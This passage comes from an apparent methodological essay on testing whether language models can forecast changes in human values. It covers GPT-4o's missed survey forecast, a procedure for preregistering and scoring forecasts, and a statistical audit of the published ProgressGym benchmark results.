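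Ghenis suggests the survey's change of mode may explain part of the fall. But acceptance fell by about six points between 2022 and 2024, when the design stayed the same. Other polls show a similar decline. In May 2026, 62% of Americans told Gallup that gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable, the lowest figure since 2016. Gallup conducted that poll by telephone, according to FOX 13 News' *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026). PRRI's *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026) also describes a dip in support since 2022.

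The study describes the fall in acceptance as short-term noise that alignment should not follow. Acceptance may well recover, but if researchers can dismiss any wrong forecast as noise after seeing the results, no survey can count as evidence against the method.

Not every value reversed. In the study, support for legal abortion rose from 50% in 2018 to 60% in 2024, while acceptance of same-sex relations went from 57% to 55%. These figures are a rough check on the moral argument theory, which implies that both should rise. The theory was right about abortion but wrong about same-sex relations, the issue with the largest argument advantage in the international study.

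The study also published forecasts of future survey results. For 2030, GPT-4o forecasts 66% acceptance of same-sex relations, with an 80% interval from 57% to 75%. In the 2024 data, its original 80% intervals contained only 59% of the results, so the study widened them by 21%. It chose that figure using the same 2024 data, so the widened intervals haven't been tested independently. The interval for marijuana in 2050 extends to an impossible 103%. Calculating it on a logit scale would have kept it below 100%.

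### How much one wave can count against a method

The result of one survey wave is weak evidence about a method's average skill. Suppose a good method beats the baseline at 70% of transitions and a worthless one at 50%. The good method then loses 30% of the time and the worthless one 50%, so a loss multiplies the odds that a method is good by 0.6. If the odds were even beforehand, a loss lowers the probability that the method is good to 37.5%, and a win raises it to 58%.

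A single survey wave can be much stronger evidence against a precise claim. If errors follow a normal distribution, GPT-4o's interval implies a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the forecast missed by nearly eight times that. The interval was far too narrow, regardless of how accurate the method is on average. One clear reversal would also refute a claim that acceptance never falls. The 2024 survey is therefore strong evidence that GPT-4o was overconfident on this question, but only modest evidence that language models forecast values poorly.

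### How to register a forecast

1. **Fix the method.** The tester should archive the code, the prompts, the exact model version and the forecasts themselves. A company may withdraw its model before the results arrive, but the stored numbers can still be scored. If the method will learn from each new wave, the plan should include the updating rule.

2. **List the questions and the data.** The plan should name every question and the last survey that the method used. It should also say what happens if the organizers delay the survey, reword a question or change the mode. For example, the main score could use only pairs of waves with the same design.

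3. **State an interval for every forecast.** The interval should include the sampling error of the future survey as well as uncertainty about opinion.

4. **Publish the baselines' forecasts too.** These need numbers and intervals of their own, so that nobody can choose a weaker baseline later.

5. **Choose the scoring rule.** Squared or absolute error works for the central forecast. For a 90% interval, a suitable penalty is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. GPT-4o's interval gets 6 + 20 × 11.3 = 232. A no-change forecast of 62% with an interval from 54% to 70% gets only 16, and an overcautious interval from 40% to 90% gets 50.

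6. **Decide about exceptional events.** The safest rule is to exclude nothing from the main score. There will nearly always be some event that could explain a miss.

7. **Deposit everything in a public registry before interviews begin.** The registry should record the date and prevent later changes.

8. **Set a rule for stopping.** Otherwise the tester can continue after bad results and stop after a good one.

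The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of waves. With five waves, the method has to win all five to reach a p-value of 1/32, which takes ten years if the survey runs every two years.

A tester who wants to check after every wave can keep a running score instead. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.4 after each win and by 0.6 after each loss. If a method without skill has an even chance of winning each time, the chance that its score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the tester can declare success as soon as the score reaches 20. The drawback is that this takes at least nine wins, or 18 years. The plan should also include a rule for giving up, for instance when the score falls below 0.1, which takes at least five losses.

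### Combining the forecast with a backtest

A backtest is most useful for choosing which method to register. Suppose the method with eight gains was the best of ten, so its corrected p-value is 0.31. If the tester registers only that method and it wins at all five later survey waves, the new p-value is 0.031 and needs no correction for the other nine methods.

Adding the backtest's gains to the later ones would bring the selection problem back. If the tester wants one combined result, Fisher's method can combine two independent p-values without mixing the gains. If *k* is their product, the combined p-value is

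p = k · (1 − ln k)

Combining 0.31 and 0.031 this way gives 0.054, so including the weak backtest makes the evidence look slightly worse than the five new waves alone. The tester must therefore decide before the first wave arrives whether to combine the results. A strong backtest can shorten the wait. If its p-value is 0.05 after all corrections, three wins in a row give a combined value of 0.038.

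This shortcut works only if the backtest is free of leakage, which is hard to establish. The combined value tests whether the method had skill in at least one of the two settings, so a good result may come entirely from the backtest. The tester should also report the two results separately.

A backtest on nine centuries may involve forecasts a hundred years ahead, whereas a new survey usually tests a forecast two or three years ahead. The survey result therefore doesn't confirm or refute the longer forecasts. If a method does well in the backtest but keeps doing poorly on new surveys at the same horizon, the tester should drop the claim that it predicts changes in values today. The earlier success may have come from leakage or overfitting, or values may no longer change the way they used to.

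## Auditing the published ProgressGym results

Qiu and colleagues published one table of scores with ProgressGym in 2024. They call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive" and use them mainly to suggest hypotheses. Readers may still treat the highest score in each column as the winner, so the table is a useful case for trying the procedure.

In the table below, "first-order" and "second-order" are the two extrapolative methods, which train on forecasts one and two centuries ahead.

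| Method | PG-Follow, DPO | PG-Predict, DPO | PG-Coevolve, DPO | PG-Follow, RLHF | PG-Predict, RLHF | PG-Coevolve, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, iterative | 7.034 | 31.683 | – | 3.579 | 23.251 | – |
| Lifelong, independent | 6.913 | 31.336 | 36.650 | 4.275 | 16.841 | 38.645 |
| First-order, iterative | 6.947 | 31.328 | – | 0.584 | 5.088 | – |
| First-order, independent | 6.784 | 30.997 | 36.538 | 6.238 | 27.156 | Failed |
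| Second-order, iterative | 6.678 | 30.073 | – | 2.550 | 18.071 | – |
| Second-order, independent | 6.624 | 29.807 | 38.959 | 6.753 | 29.489 | Failed |

"Failed" means the method damaged the AI model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. A dash marks a combination the researchers skipped, partly for lack of money and partly because the method didn't suit the task.

### Trials and repeated runs

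The 28 scores and two failures come from 12 methods: three approaches, each in an iterative and an independent version, with both RLHF and DPO. With eight transitions, the Bonferroni correction allows at most 12 trials, so one of these methods could pass only by beating the baseline in every round. Readers can't check whether any did, because the table gives only totals, not scores for each round.

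The researchers also chose the training settings for the stand-in models after what they describe as a careful search "to maximize the injection of historical values", and they sometimes departed from the chosen settings. They don't say how many settings they tried. The search shaped the record that every alignment method had to match, though it didn't directly favor any one method. Settings that make the centuries look more distinct may also exaggerate chance features of the surviving text.

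The paper reports no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars, so each score appears to come from a single run with the 8-billion-parameter models. Cost is a likely reason. In a funding application titled *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, ProgressGym's project lead, Tianyi Qiu, describes the evaluation as lengthy and says it needs a machine with eight A100 processors. He asked for $10,000 to improve the software and run the leaderboard for a month, but the application raised nothing.

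### How small the differences are

With DPO, PG-Follow scores range from 6.624 to 7.034 out of 8, or an average similarity of 0.828 to 0.879 per round. The best two methods differ by 0.087 in total, or about 0.011 per round.

Whether a difference of 0.087 is meaningful depends on how much scores vary between runs of the same method. Suppose the total has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. Two equally good methods would then score at least 0.087 apart in more than half of comparisons. Detecting a real difference of that size with 80% power would take about 21 runs of each method. Those runs would average out only the randomness in training, because they would all reuse the same eight rounds of history.

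PG-Predict should add information, since it also compares the AI model with centuries the model hasn't learned from yet. The next table shows each DPO score divided by the number of comparisons, assumed to be 8 for PG-Follow and 36 for PG-Predict.

| Method, with DPO | PG-Follow average | PG-Predict average |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, iterative | 0.879 | 0.880 |
| Lifelong, independent | 0.864 | 0.870 |
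| First-order, iterative | 0.868 | 0.870 |
| First-order, independent | 0.848 | 0.861 |
| Second-order, iterative | 0.835 | 0.835 |
| Second-order, independent | 0.828 | 0.828 |

The two columns are almost the same. If later centuries were harder to match than the current one, the PG-Predict averages should be lower, although the formula's use of maxima raises them a little. The stand-ins for different centuries may be so alike that it hardly matters which one the AI model is compared with, or the AI models may resemble the later stand-ins because they all derive from Llama 3. Either way, a method could get these PG-Predict scores without forecasting anything.

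Extrapolation didn't help with PG-Predict either. A method that trains on a forecast of the next century or two should do comparatively better when later centuries count, even though it may match the current one badly. Among the iterative DPO methods, second-order extrapolation trails the lifelong method by 0.045 per comparison in both tasks, and first-order extrapolation trails it by about 0.01 in both.

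The order of the DPO scores fits a simpler explanation: extrapolation amplifies noise. In the earlier worked example, noise damaged the training data least for a lifelong method, more for straight-line extrapolation and most for quadratic extrapolation. The DPO scores fall in the same order in both tasks and for both versions of each method. This is suggestive, but with one run per method it could be chance.

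PG-Coevolve is the only task in which an extrapolative method leads with DPO. Second-order extrapolation beats the lifelong method by 2.309 points, or about 0.05 per comparison if the full score is 45. (All four scores exceed 36, so this task must have used more comparisons than PG-Predict seems to have used.) This lead is the table's best evidence for extrapolation, but the lifelong method with RLHF scored 38.645, only 0.314 below the top score. The simulated population also learns directly from the next century's stand-in in every round, so part of each score does not come from the alignment method. A run without AI influence would show how much, but the researchers report none.

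### Broken models in the RLHF columns

The RLHF scores vary far more, from 0.584 to 6.753 in PG-Follow. If all eight rounds had worked, a total of 0.584 would mean an average similarity of about 0.07. Lists of positive numbers rarely have a similarity that low, so most of those rounds probably counted as zero because the model gave no usable answers.

Comparing scores on the two tasks suggests when the models broke. In PG-Follow every round counts equally, but in PG-Predict the first round seems to have eight comparisons, the second seven, and so on down to one. A model that breaks early therefore loses a smaller share of its PG-Predict score than of its PG-Follow score. For each iterative RLHF method, the next table gives the number of working rounds that best fits both totals.

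| Iterative method, with RLHF | Working rounds | PG-Follow average in those rounds | PG-Predict average in those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | First 4 | 3.579 / 4 = 0.895 | 23.251 / 26 = 0.894 |
| Second-order | First 3 | 2.550 / 3 = 0.850 | 18.071 / 21 = 0.861 |
| First-order | First 1 | 0.584 / 1 = 0.584 | 5.088 / 8 = 0.636 |

The lifelong method's close match is hard to explain unless the model worked normally for four centuries and then stopped giving usable answers. While it worked, it matched the stand-ins slightly better than the best DPO method did on average over all eight rounds. This makes the total of 3.579 a poor measure of how well the method tracks values, though it doesn't make RLHF the better technique, since the early centuries may be easier to match. Only the scores for each round could confirm the pattern.

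The independent versions' results are harder to interpret. The lifelong version's total of 4.275 is consistent with about five working rounds out of eight, and the first-order version's total with seven, but moderately low similarity in every round would give the same totals. The second-order version averaged 0.844, so it probably worked in every round. It has the highest RLHF score in both tasks, perhaps mainly because none of its rounds failed.

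Qiu and colleagues attribute second-order extrapolation's lead in PG-Follow to its greater stability and robustness against catastrophic failures, but other entries in the table don't support that explanation. The iterative version of the same method seems to have broken after three rounds, one round sooner than the lifelong method. The independent version failed PG-Coevolve altogether, while the lifelong method completed it.

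The same problem affects the researchers' hypothesis that DPO is the better building block. They count 13 wins for DPO in 15 direct comparisons with RLHF. Two of these wins are the PG-Coevolve failures, and another ten are over RLHF methods whose totals may contain zeros for broken rounds. The last is for second-order independent extrapolation in PG-Predict, where DPO leads by 0.318, or less than 0.01 per comparison. DPO was clearly more reliable in these runs, though different RLHF settings might have prevented the failures. It is unclear whether DPO also matches values better when both techniques work.

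### The missing baselines

The table includes neither a no-change baseline nor an unmodified model. The lifelong methods, which the researchers call baselines, can't replace them because training with these methods can also damage a model.

For PG-Follow, a no-change baseline would compare each century's stand-in with the one before it. The paper's maps of cosine similarity between every pair of stand-ins provide most of the data needed to score it. Its total score is the sum of the eight values next to the diagonal on the map that combines all 19 dimensions. Similarity either stays high or generally falls as centuries get further apart, so neighboring centuries should be among the most similar pairs. The baseline is therefore likely to score well.

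The next table gives the skill of the best and worst DPO methods for several possible values of the average similarity between neighbors.

| Similarity between neighbors | No-change total | Skill of best DPO method | Skill of worst DPO method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6.40 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.85 | 6.80 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| 0.88 | 7.04 | −0.01 | −0.43 |
| 0.95 | 7.60 | −1.4 | −2.4 |

The best method's break-even point is a similarity of 0.879 between neighboring stand-ins. Above that, the baseline of keeping the previous century's stand-in would beat every method in the table, even though only the methods use the current century's answers.

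An unmodified-model baseline would be just as easy to add. The AI model starts by default as a copy of the initial stand-in, so a tester could skip the training step and score the same copy in every round. This copy corresponds to the row for the starting century on the similarity maps. It would probably score well on moral foundations in every round, but its scores on worldviews would probably fall over time.

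The maps for the second set of century models include a Llama 3 control, but their values aren't comparable with the scores in the table. The researchers trained that set of models later and rescaled the similarities before plotting them.

### The third hypothesis and its p-value

The researchers also propose that, for a given task and training technique, performance is a "monotone or unimodal function" of the order of extrapolation. This means that, from the lifelong method (order zero) to first-order and then second-order extrapolation, scores only rise or only fall (monotone), or rise to a single peak and then fall (unimodal).

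In support, they report that scores are monotone in 7 of 10 settings, compared with 3.33 expected by chance, and give a one-tailed p-value of 0.01955. Three different scores can come in six orders, two of which are monotone, so the chance for each setting is 1/3. The probability of seven or more is

P(X ≥ 7) = Σₖ₌₇¹⁰ C(10, k) · (1/3)ᵏ · (2/3)¹⁰⁻ᵏ = 1161 / 59049 ≈ 0.0197

Rounding 1/3 to 0.333 gives the published figure, so the arithmetic is essentially right. The choice of what to count is less secure.

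Only six settings have three scores in monotone order. The seventh must be PG-Coevolve with RLHF, where the lifelong method scored 38.645 and both extrapolative methods failed. If the failures are treated as zeros, the scores fall and then tie, but this doesn't show how first-order and second-order extrapolation differ. If this setting isn't counted as monotone, the count is 6 of 9.

The settings are also far from independent. PG-Follow and PG-Predict use the same fixed history and training procedure, and all four pairs of settings that differ only in the task show the same pattern. Counting each pair once leaves six settings, including the two for PG-Coevolve, and even these rely on the same stand-ins and questionnaire.

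The wording of the hypothesis matters more than either of these choices. Of the six possible orders, two are monotone and two peak in the middle, so "monotone or unimodal" fits two-thirds of random orders. It fails only when first-order extrapolation comes last. Chance alone would produce an average of 6.67 matches in 10, which is close to the 7 found.

| What the test counts | Result | p-value |
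|---|---|---|
| Monotone settings, as published | 7 of 10 | 0.020 |
| Leaving out the setting with two failures | 6 of 9 | 0.042 |
| Counting PG-Follow and PG-Predict as one | 4 of 6 | 0.10 |
| Making both changes | 3 of 5 | 0.21 |
| Monotone or unimodal settings, all ten | 7 of 10 | 0.56 |

The hypothesis is supposed to hold in every setting, so the three exceptions are counterexamples if we take the scores at face value, but they are weak ones. Two are the iterative RLHF runs in which the first-order method seems to have broken after one round. In the third, PG-Coevolve with DPO, the first-order method came last by 0.112 points, which a repeat run could easily reverse.

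First-order extrapolation did worse than both alternatives only in the same three cases. In the other settings with three scores, it came second. Qiu and colleagues note that it never came first, and suggest that this hints at the sophistication of moral progress. Broken models and noise explain the pattern at least as well.

The researchers formed the hypothesis by looking at these same scores, so any p-value from them is too favorable. They acknowledge this and call the figure an "intuition pump", not rigorous evidence. A fair test would need new runs, preferably with orders above two, since three points can barely distinguish between curves.

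### What the table supports

A careful summary of the table would be:

*In what appear to be single runs with 8-billion-parameter models, six methods based on DPO reproduced the answers of language models trained on historical text, with an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.88. Methods based on RLHF often appear to have broken the model, and two of them failed to complete PG-Coevolve.*

This is a claim about reproduction, the weakest of the five kinds. The table lacks the baselines needed to support a claim about following or prediction, and the nearly identical averages for PG-Follow and PG-Predict give little reason to expect any skill at prediction.

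The following additions would support a stronger claim, with the cheapest first:

1. **Publish the score for every round.** PKU-Alignment documents that the software evaluates the AI model at every step, so if the researchers kept the logs this needs no new runs. It would show which rounds failed and allow a sign-flip test.

2. **Score the no-change baseline and the unmodified model.** Neither needs any training. The average of past centuries and a straight trend should follow.

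3. **Repeat every run with different random seeds.** Five runs of each method would give a first estimate of the noise and show how many more the tester needs. The tester should report failures separately from similarity, so that a broken model doesn't look like a poor forecaster.

4. **Train a second stand-in for each century with the same settings.** Comparing the two would give the upper limit for the skill scores.

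5. **Score each horizon separately.** The current PG-Predict total mixes them.

6. **Vary the order and the distance of the extrapolation independently.** The published methods change both at once. A quadratic curve extended by one century and a straight line extended by two would show which change lowers the score.

7. **Run PG-Coevolve without any AI influence.** The difference between this score and a method's score would measure what the method contributed.

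8. **Repeat the main comparison with larger and cleaner models.** PKU-Alignment offers the 70-billion-parameter models as an option for both the stand-in and the AI model. They come from Llama 3 too, so a claim about prediction would also need period-trained models.

The first four could show whether any of the methods follows these stand-ins better than a model that never changes. For prediction, the tester should choose one method in advance using simulated histories, because anyone who designs a new method will already be familiar with the nine centuries from the published scores.
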